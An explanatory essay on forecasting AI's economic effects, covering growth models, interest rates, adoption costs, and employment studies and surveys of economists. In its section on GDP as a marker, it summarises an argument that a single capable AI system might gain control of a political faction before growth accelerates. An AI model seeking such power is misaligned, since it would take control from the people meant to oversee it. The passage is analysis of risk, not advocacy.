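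Restrepo's result seems to contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's, since output in Restrepo's model explodes only if computing power does. The results differ only because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model, while in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument a richer economy builds chips faster, which makes it richer still. The dispute is therefore largely about whether more money can speed up the building of chip factories and power stations. If they can expand only at a fixed pace, Restrepo's steady growth is the better guide.

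Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do *every* task. But if people always have to do 5 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of such tasks include helping someone with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building. Making the other 95 percent of tasks free would raise output to about 3.6 times its old level, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and workers don't switch tasks. An increase of that size could miss every growth threshold if it took 50 years.

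### GDP as a marker

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring AI progress by economic growth. He argues that what matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before growth accelerates, because the two events may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. Speeding up the world economy means building factories, displacing established firms and making AI cheaper than people in a great many jobs. A single very capable system might gain control of a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

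Kokotajlo offers a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth picked up only around 1850. Someone in Mexico who waited for the change to appear in growth statistics would have noticed it three centuries too late. The essay argues only that growth and shifts in power are loosely connected, which is hard to dispute, and not that growth must come last.

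Kokotajlo acknowledges that world GDP is concrete and easy to measure, but prefers an imprecise definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, and suggests the market value of leading AI projects as a better substitute. This is persuasive if the concern is losing control of AI, but less so if the forecast is about jobs, where the economy is the subject. Growth has an advantage over most definitions of AGI there, because statistical offices publish it, nobody at an AI company chooses the tasks, and a developer can't train a model to do well on it.

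Growth figures can still mislead. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit real growth. They expect competitive pressure to lead firms to use unchecked output, so measured activity could rise quickly while much of it fails to do what anyone wanted. Growth figures can also understate AI's capabilities. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses a world in which governments keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine, so very capable systems exist without making everybody rich.

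GDP also depends on prices, which AI would change enormously. To add up computers and haircuts, statisticians weight each by its price. Suppose the best computer of the early 1970s cost $5 million. At that price per unit of computing, one modern desktop would count as $500 trillion of output, several times what the world produces in a year. Statisticians avoid this by updating the prices regularly, so a product that becomes nearly free soon counts for very little. That is reasonable, but it means AI could do a vast amount of new work and add little to measured GDP.

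### What interest rates imply

Growth statistics describe the past, but interest rates contain a forecast. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version,

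real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe

where "real" means after inflation. When the three wrote, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 1.5 percent. They concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, whether beneficial or disastrous, within those 30 years.

The argument works better against confident forecasts than against cautious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that impatience is 1 percent and the economy grows by 2 percent, so the 30-year interest rate is 3 percent. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 30 percent after 20 years, the rate would be about 12 percent. But if they gave that jump a 10 percent chance, the rate would be only about 3.3 percent, and at even odds it would be about 5.1 percent. Bond payments are worth more to investors in futures without the jump, when they are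 poorer, so those futures weigh more heavily in the bond's price. A low rate is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but it does little to show whether they give it a 10 percent chance.

Other factors move interest rates, including government borrowing and the demand for safe assets. People who expect AI to bring growth but take their own jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

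*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if investors saw each model as a step towards explosive growth. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases lowered investors' expectations of growth, or made extreme outcomes, good and bad, seem less likely. There were only a few such releases, and other news also affects bond yields.

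All of this evidence reflects what investors believe about growth, catastrophe and their own incomes, and doesn't directly show what AI will be able to do. An investor who expected AI to match people at every desk job by 2030, but also expected the world economy to keep growing at 3 percent, would have no reason to sell bonds.

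## From the ability to do work to changes in employment

Before a machine that can do a job replaces a worker, an employer has to find it cheaper than the worker, counting everything else the machine requires, and fit it into the firm. For employment in the occupation to fall much, many other employers have to do the same. Even then, employment may not fall if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more.

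### What an AI-written report costs

Suppose a consultancy pays an analyst $40 an hour, and a market report takes five hours, so each report costs $200. An AI system can draft one for $5. The analyst spends an hour checking each draft, at a cost of $40, and has to write one report in five from scratch because the draft is unusable. On average, a report now costs

$5 + $40 + (0.2 × $200) = $85

The AI itself accounts for very little of that cost. If the system were free, a report would still cost $80, whereas halving either the checking time or the failure rate would save $20. This firm would therefore gain much more from a more reliable model than from a cheaper one.

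The firm will also need analysts until it trusts the drafts enough to stop checking them. Each report takes an average of two hours of an analyst's time, one for checking and one for occasional rewrites, so output per analyst hour has risen two and a half times. Fewer analysts can produce the same number of reports.

That trust depends on how often mistakes go unnoticed. If one draft in 50 contains an error that the analyst misses, and each such error costs the firm $10,000, the average cost of a report rises by $200, to $285. The firm would then do better without the system, unless its analysts also make such errors fairly often when they work alone. A mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until somebody sues, but programmers can easily catch many errors by running tests, which is probably one reason AI spread early in software.

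The firm must also pay once to connect the system to its files, decide what it may see, retrain staff and settle who is liable. If this comes to $200,000 and each report saves $115, the firm breaks even after about 1,740 reports. A consultancy that writes 10,000 reports a year would recover the money in about two months, but one that writes 100 a year would need more than 17 years and would sensibly wait for somebody to sell a ready-made version.

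### Four dates for one technology

Suppose developers build a system in 2030 that can do all of a bookkeeper's job, and 10 percent of firms use it in 2032, 50 percent in 2037 and 90 percent in 2042. Forecasters who all expect these events could still give dates up to 12 years apart, because they use different thresholds. The date is 2030 if the threshold is AI being *able* to do the job, 2032 if it is use by a noticeable minority of firms, 2037 if it is use by the typical firm, and 2042 if it is the near disappearance of the old way of working.

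If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises by about 4 percentage points a year in 2032 and 11 points a year in 2037. Bookkeepers' jobs would therefore change fastest about seven years after the system first existed, and employment figures for 2032 might show little change.

The share of firms that have adopted the system also differs from the share of workers who use it. Large firms usually adopt first, as we would expect from the break-even calculation, so half of all bookkeepers could be working with the system well before half of all firms have it.

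Adoption figures also depend on what is counted. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, report that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early this year. The share was 64 percent among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83 percent among those with 1,000 or more. Their survey covered some 7,000 firms, and those using AI did so mainly in support functions. Only 31 percent of the users had already seen productivity gains, so the adoption rate drops to about 21 percent if it includes only firms that have benefited.

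By the looser count, more than half of French firms were using AI within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, twice as fast as adoption of the hypothetical bookkeeping system. But most of these firms were using AI to help with parts of jobs, and none could yet buy a system that did all of a typical job.

### Kapoor and Narayanan on slow diffusion

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the date when AI reaches a capability threshold is the wrong one to watch. They say that even if a general-purpose system reached an agreed threshold, industries would need many complementary innovations before it made them more productive, and those innovations spread only as fast as people and organisations change. In their view, if a company declared that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and policymakers would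 have no reason to act differently the next day.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four steps: a method (such as a large language model), a product built on it (such as an AI code editor), early adoption, and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the product. RAND's division into capability, deployment and transformation is similar, but Narayanan places more emphasis on the difference between a model and a useful product. He points out that tests of models don't show whether products are useful.

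Electricity is the usual precedent. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts from the shaft drove every machine. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings and managers who knew how to run them, and many owners waited until their old plants wore out. Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s. A firm that uses AI only in its support functions resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with a motor but kept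 the shaft.

Sarma and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely too heavily on this history: software reaches customers through the cloud almost at once, and capable AI might help deploy itself. Fast delivery is only a partial answer because, as with electric motors, getting the technology isn't the slow part of adopting it. A firm can get access to a model in an afternoon, and most French firms evidently have access already.

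The objection that AI could deploy itself is more serious, because deployment is the slow part. An AI system that could read a firm's records, write the software to connect itself to them and draft the new procedures would also supply the complementary innovations. If this halved every delay in the bookkeeping example, the dates for 10, 50 and 90 percent adoption would move from 2032, 2037 and 2042 to 2031, mid-2033 and 2036. The system would do little to speed up a regulator or shorten a contract with an existing supplier.

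*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's wider argument, objects that they understate AI's impact. It quotes them as rejecting the view of AI as a "humanlike intelligence", both now and probably in future. Whether they are right matters because a factory has to rebuild itself around a new kind of motor but not around a new employee, who learns how the place works and fits in. If AI could learn on the job as well as a person, electrification would be a poor guide to its effects, and a sudden increase in job applicants would be a better one. Today's systems are still weak at learning from experience, so the electrification precedent holds up fairly well for them. It may not hold for AI that meets the stricter definitions of AGI, which is the kind of AI Kapoor and Narayanan's title refers to.

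They also extend the argument to safety, where it is least convincing, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it spreads.

### When prices fall

Once firms have adopted a system, the effect on employment depends on how customers respond. Economists describe the response with the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If productivity in an occupation doubles and the price of its work halves, purchases rise by a factor of 2^ε, where ε is the elasticity. Each unit now needs half as much labour, so

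employment after / employment before = 2^ε / 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

With the same technology, employment falls by 29 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent if it is 1.5. If the elasticity is exactly 1, employment does not change, as with the ten translators whose clients ordered twice as many pages.

The calculation assumes that firms pass all of their savings on to customers. They may not, especially if they have few competitors. The table shows the change in employment when productivity doubles but the price falls by less:

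| Elasticity | Price falls by half | Price falls by a quarter | Price stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% | −50% |
| 1 | 0 | −33% | −50% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% | −50% |

Even customers who are very sensitive to price can't save jobs if the price hardly moves. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and no significant fall in their selling prices. They also expect a moderately negative effect on employment, which is what the right-hand side of the table would suggest. (The savings don't vanish. Owners or remaining staff will spend them on something, and that creates work in other occupations.)

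The formula also stops working when automation is complete. With an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold rise in productivity would more than triple employment, provided that the price falls in proportion and customers keep wanting more. But if the system then learns to do the rest of the job as well as a person and more cheaply, each unit needs no labour, and employment can fall towards zero at any elasticity. An occupation could therefore grow for years because of AI and then shrink very quickly. Rising employment among radiologists, for example, would be weak evidence about what happens once a system can do everything they do.

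### More code than software

Software is the best place to see how much of a gain in one task reaches the customer, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the company later reversed no larger a share of them than before. The changes written by AI were also larger than the others, with a median of 66 lines against 41, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

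The company had trouble reviewing the code changes. AI came to write about 90 percent of pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by letting more changes skip human review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to final acceptance.

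Both sides of the argument over diffusion can cite this study. People became the bottleneck, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but the company then partly automated the bottleneck. It is hard to judge whether that was wise from the share of changes the company reversed, because a badly designed change can keep working for years while making every later change harder. The study also covers only one company, whose managers wanted the experiment to succeed.

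For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, with data on the developers' use of AI. They matched developers who took up a tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared the two groups over time. Autocomplete, which finishes a line as the programmer types, raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative rise was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

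Most of the gain did not reach users. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the developers started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total app use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. At that elasticity, if writing code and everything else each make up half of the work, writing 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Better coding agents would therefore add almost nothing until AI also got better at deciding what to build, testing it and getting it to customers. The equal split is an assumption, but the 24 percent it implies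 is close to the 30 percent they observed.

The lack of a rise in usage has a different cause. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, so the elasticity of demand for apps as a whole, measured by time, may be close to zero. A company that builds software for its own accountants doesn't face that limit, so data from app marketplaces probably understate the gains.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

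The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from American payroll data held by ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

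From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 percent of its November 2022 level instead of 110 percent). With data to July 2025, this shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of job losses across the economy.

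Imas expected AI to affect wages before employment. In these payrolls the order is the reverse so far, with little adjustment in base pay.

The 19 percent figure is a gap in employment between young workers in exposed occupations and those in other occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Suppose 200 young workers would have split evenly between the two groups. If ten of them become electricians instead of junior programmers, the exposed group has 90 workers and the other has 110, a gap of 18 percent, with nobody out of work. A shift like this accounts for part of the real gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group.

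Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't estimate how much of the gap AI caused, but several details suggest AI contributed. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and adjusting for exposure to higher interest rates hardly changes it. They also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no such pattern in the second.

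Other details point away from AI. Trends in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees cuts this difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

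The education result can be read in two ways. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so if employers have become less willing to hire new graduates for some unrelated reason, AI will wrongly appear to be the cause. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second reading but doesn't prove it.

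### Denmark, France and Canada

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked large surveys of chatbot use to Danish government records of pay and working hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), they report that most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbot initiatives, that workers report benefits, and that new AI-related tasks are widespread. Yet they find no effect on earnings or recorded hours for either individual workers or workplaces. They compared changes in earnings and hours for people and workplaces that adopted AI with changes for others. The estimates in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including for early-career jobs and the workers who report the largest gains.

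French data look more like the American data. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms. In a survey of the euro area, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more heavily expect more employment growth. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI creates the jobs, since growing firms probably have more money to spend on AI.

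In November, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not.

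In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) put unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 above 20 percent by mid-2026 and found that the weakness in the youth job market was concentrated among teenagers. Few teenagers are junior programmers or paralegals, and many work in shops and restaurants, where a language model can't do most of the job, so something other than AI must explain much of the weakness.

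### Why the studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from scale. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them started out in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall in that small group lowers total employment by about 1 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out only effects above 2 percent, so a Danish workplace could have treated its young applicants as American firms did without a detectable change in its total hours.

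The Danish null result for early-career jobs is harder to reconcile with the American gap. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Danish estimate covers two years and the American one covers three and a half, during which the gap kept widening and AI agents replaced chatbots for much programming work. A worker-level comparison also misses graduates whom nobody hires, because they have no employer and no recorded hours that could fall.

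The result also depends on which groups a study compares. Suppose firms with AI win customers from firms without it, so firms with AI add 5 percent to their staff while the others lose 15 percent. A study that compares the two will find that AI is associated with job growth, even if total employment has fallen. Comparing occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, avoids this problem but mixes the effect of AI with everything else that has happened to office work since 2022. In the United States, that includes the end of a hiring boom at technology companies, though the gap remains when those companies are left out.

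The timing of these changes is another check on whether AI caused them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research in the United States and Britain that finds similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year has some other cause. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, which is too early for generative AI to be the only cause.

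Studies in the United States, France and Canada find that the change in exposed occupations shows up mainly in hiring, with little or no sign of more people losing their jobs. A cautious employer would be expected to react this way to any technology, because not replacing someone who leaves is cheaper and less unpleasant than firing someone who wants to stay. A firm that loses a fifth of its staff every year and replaces half of them shrinks by 10 percent a year without layoffs.

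### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

Announcements of AI layoffs won't reveal that kind of decline, and they may include cuts that AI didn't cause. The DG Trésor, the economic department of the French finance ministry, says the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, but warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. They are tempted to do so because citing AI makes them sound modern, when admitting that they hired too many people or lost customers would make them sound badly run.

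Better evidence would compare departures from exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firms, regardless of the reasons the firms gave. In the ADP data, young people have become less likely to leave or lose a job since 2022, and the likelihood fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, departures from those jobs should have risen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one California study with suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. AI may be causing some layoffs, but at present too few to explain what is happening to young people.

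### Effects before AGI and long after it

AI can lead employers to hire fewer juniors before AGI exists. Suppose a law firm's two trainees spend half their time summarising documents, and an AI system takes over that work. The next year, the firm hires only one trainee, even though the system can't do a trainee's whole job, let alone most economically valuable work. Even the best AI system on the Remote Labor Index failed more than four-fifths of the projects. Entry-level jobs are unusually exposed to such hiring cuts because so much of the work is routine, written down and easy for a senior colleague to check.

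Employers' expectations can make the effect appear even earlier. A permanent contract commits an employer for years, so a French firm that expects to need fewer people in 2029 has a reason to hire fewer in 2026, even if the AI it has now is no use to it. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, some people will still have missed out on a first job because of it.

Total employment could fall long after any capability threshold is reached, for the same reasons that the bookkeeping system takes until 2042 to reach 90 percent of firms. Elastic demand could delay the fall further, or raise employment until the last tasks are automated. The chance of a job effect *without* AGI, which a conditional forecast can easily omit, is therefore large for some groups and small for others. A forecaster who thinks AI caused most of the American gap could say that a double-digit effect on young people in exposed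 occupations has already happened, and still expect a 5 percent fall in total employment to come a decade after AGI. The forecaster would need to specify the group of workers before anyone could compare either date with another forecast.

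## Forecasts of employment under rapid AI progress

People who expect employment to hold up may doubt that AI will advance quickly, or they may expect rapid progress that still leaves most people in work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about these beliefs separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. All the forecasts are for the United States.

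The survey took eight hours on average, so respondents probably gave it much more thought than people give most questionnaires. Its length may also have put people off, even though experts earned $100 an hour. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those on the invitation list, and only two came from a group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and region, but they couldn't correct for the traits that make someone willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts.

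### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | At least as good as any freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews like a capable PhD student's | Quick but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
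| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints | Could replace nearly all customer service staff | Matches any paralegal or bookkeeper, and runs a company like a very competent chief executive |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

An ability counts only if the system costs no more than a suitable professional earned in 2025 for the same working time, and the system usually has to be at least as reliable as that professional. The scenarios leave out adoption, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using AI for everything it could do. The rapid scenario is therefore close to a demanding work-based definition of AGI, and unlike LEAP's definition, it includes robots.

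Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate and 14 percent to rapid. AI experts gave 16 percent to rapid progress, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

The same people would probably give rapid progress a higher chance if they answered today. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the original sample, though the two samples differ in other ways too. The best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, well beyond the eight-hour jobs of the slow scenario. Household robots are much further behind, so a panel would have to decide how much weight to give each area.

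### What economists expect for jobs and growth

These are the economists' median forecasts, in percent. Growth is the yearly average over the preceding five years, and the 2025 figures are the starting points Karger and colleagues used.

| | 2025 | Overall forecast | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
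| Participation, 2050 | | 58.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

The economists think moderate or rapid progress is more likely than not, yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the current rate. In their written explanations, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Even under rapid progress, they expect growth far below the 10 percent that Nadella proposed as a benchmark. Still, the extra growth under rapid progress would compound, making the economy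 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast.

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation under rapid progress to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. Participation was 62 percent in February 2026, and by 2050 it is forecast to fall by 7 points if progress is rapid and by 2.8 points if it is slow. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI, which is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. Some people might leave work by choice. One economist in the survey thought AI could make people wealthy enough to prefer leisure.

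This calculation assumes that AI hardly affects labour force participation in the slow scenario. The US Congressional Budget Office projects a participation rate of about 62.2 percent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey. That is three points above the economists' forecast for slow progress. If the office's projection is a better guide to a world without much AI, then AI accounts for the whole fall in participation under rapid progress, and the labour force would have about 19 million fewer people because of AI.

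Karger and colleagues describe the declines forecast under rapid AI progress as large but not unprecedented, since labor force participation was also low before many women entered the workforce. However, the official monthly series began in 1948 and has never been as low as 55 percent.

The medians also hide large differences within each group. Economists who expected growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 under rapid progress put participation in 2050 at 46.6 percent, and those who expected slower growth put it at 58 percent. Among superforecasters the two figures were 30 and 59 percent, though only ten expected the faster growth. Those ten seem to have imagined an economy that no longer needs most people's work, and the overall superforecaster median of 54.6 percent is a poor summary of their views.

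### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI's abilities would improve, and much less over how quickly firms would adopt AI or how well it could substitute for people.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the best-known extremes, Acemoglu's estimate of a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years and the economist Anton Korinek's scenarios in which the economy grows by up to 18 percent a year. The first of its three explanations is that the two disagree about which jobs AI can automate. Acemoglu took his numbers from early chatbots, while Korinek was modelling an economy after AGI, so their results would differ even if they agreed about everything else.

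Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on people who had all read the same descriptions of AI. They combined the economists' probabilities into one distribution and measured its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. They then divided the variance among four sources. For participation in 2050, the shares were:

| Source of the variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about participation within a scenario | 56.7% |
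| Differences between economists about participation within a scenario | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Differences between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts of labor force participation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about how a given scenario would affect participation rather than how likely each scenario is. This is also true of the forecasts for 2030, where disagreement about effects accounts for 11.6 percent of the variance and disagreement about the likelihood of the scenarios accounts for 0.2 percent. AI experts, superforecasters and the public show the same pattern.

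The 0.2 percent is so small because it is the product of two small quantities:

variance from disagreement about AI progress = variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress × (difference that rapid progress makes)²

Half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of between 7 and 20 percent, so their probabilities don't vary much. The published shares also imply that, on average, they expect rapid progress to lower participation in 2050 by only about 3.7 percentage points. Even if half of them were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it wouldn't happen, the variance from this disagreement would be only about 3.5, compared with 18 from disagreement about effects.

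The method can also produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example of two imaginary forecasters, one who gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and one who gives it 10 percent. Both think it would raise growth by several percentage points. The forecasters' disagreement about the odds produces more than three times as much variance as their disagreement about the effects. Cunningham would therefore be right about a group of people who all expected rapid progress to transform the economy.

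The 39.7 percent may include some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so two economists who disagree only about which of those is more likely appear to disagree about the economy. This can't matter much, because the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 2.2 points apart. Respondents may also have pictured different AI for the same scenario. Karger and colleagues consider this a limited problem, based on the written explanations, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

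A more serious problem is that the scenarios stop in 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three scenarios, and another saw a substantial chance of a sudden takeoff between 2030 and 2050 in any of them. If a third economist thought AI would stall after 2030, their disagreement with the other two about AI could be counted as a disagreement about the economy. The 2030 results avoid this problem and are in the same direction, but 2030 leaves little time for even very capable AI to affect participation.

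If beliefs about AI drove economists' employment forecasts, those who gave rapid progress an above-average chance should have forecast lower participation than the rest. Their forecasts were one point lower for 2030 but two points higher for 2050. Cunningham's view may still explain the gap between the most extreme published forecasts, which come from people who made very different assumptions about AI, but it doesn't explain why economists who read the same scenario disagree by ten points or more.

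### Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent

The scenario forecasts give a rough idea of how much a change of mind about AI would matter. With the economists' average probabilities, the weighted forecast for participation in 2050 is

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.14 × 55.0 ≈ 57.6 percent

If the chance of rapid progress rises to 50 percent and the other two shrink in proportion, the result is

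0.224 × 59.2 + 0.276 × 57.0 + 0.50 × 55.0 ≈ 56.5 percent

So more than tripling the chance of rapid progress lowers the forecast by only about one point.

Changing the expected effects makes a much larger difference. A quarter of economists expected participation of 57.1 percent or less under slow progress, 55.0 or less under moderate and 50.0 or less under rapid. Another quarter expected at least 60.6, 60.4 and 60.0 percent, respectively. With the original probabilities, the lower figures give a weighted forecast of 55.1 percent and the higher figures give 60.4. This 5.3-point gap is larger than the 4.2-point gap between a forecast that assumes slow progress and one that assumes rapid progress.

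These weighted forecasts are approximations because they combine average probabilities with median participation figures. This is one reason the calculation gives 57.6 percent, while the economists' own overall median was 58.3 percent. News that made rapid progress much more likely would probably also change the effects economists expect rapid progress to have.

A small shift in the middle forecast can also come with a larger shift in the risk of an extreme result. In the combined distribution, the chance that labor force participation falls below 45 percent by 2050 is about 14 percent under rapid progress and about 4 percent overall. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent would roughly double the overall figure, to about 8 percent. That increase would matter to a government preparing for mass withdrawal from work, even if it could be ignored when planning for the middle forecast.

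### Amodei's 10 to 20 percent

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was about 4 percent at the start of 2025. By May 2026, the earliest date in his forecast, there had been no job losses close to that scale. At the American firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed, total employment was higher in June 2026 than before ChatGPT's release. Amodei could still be right, since his forecast runs until May 2030.

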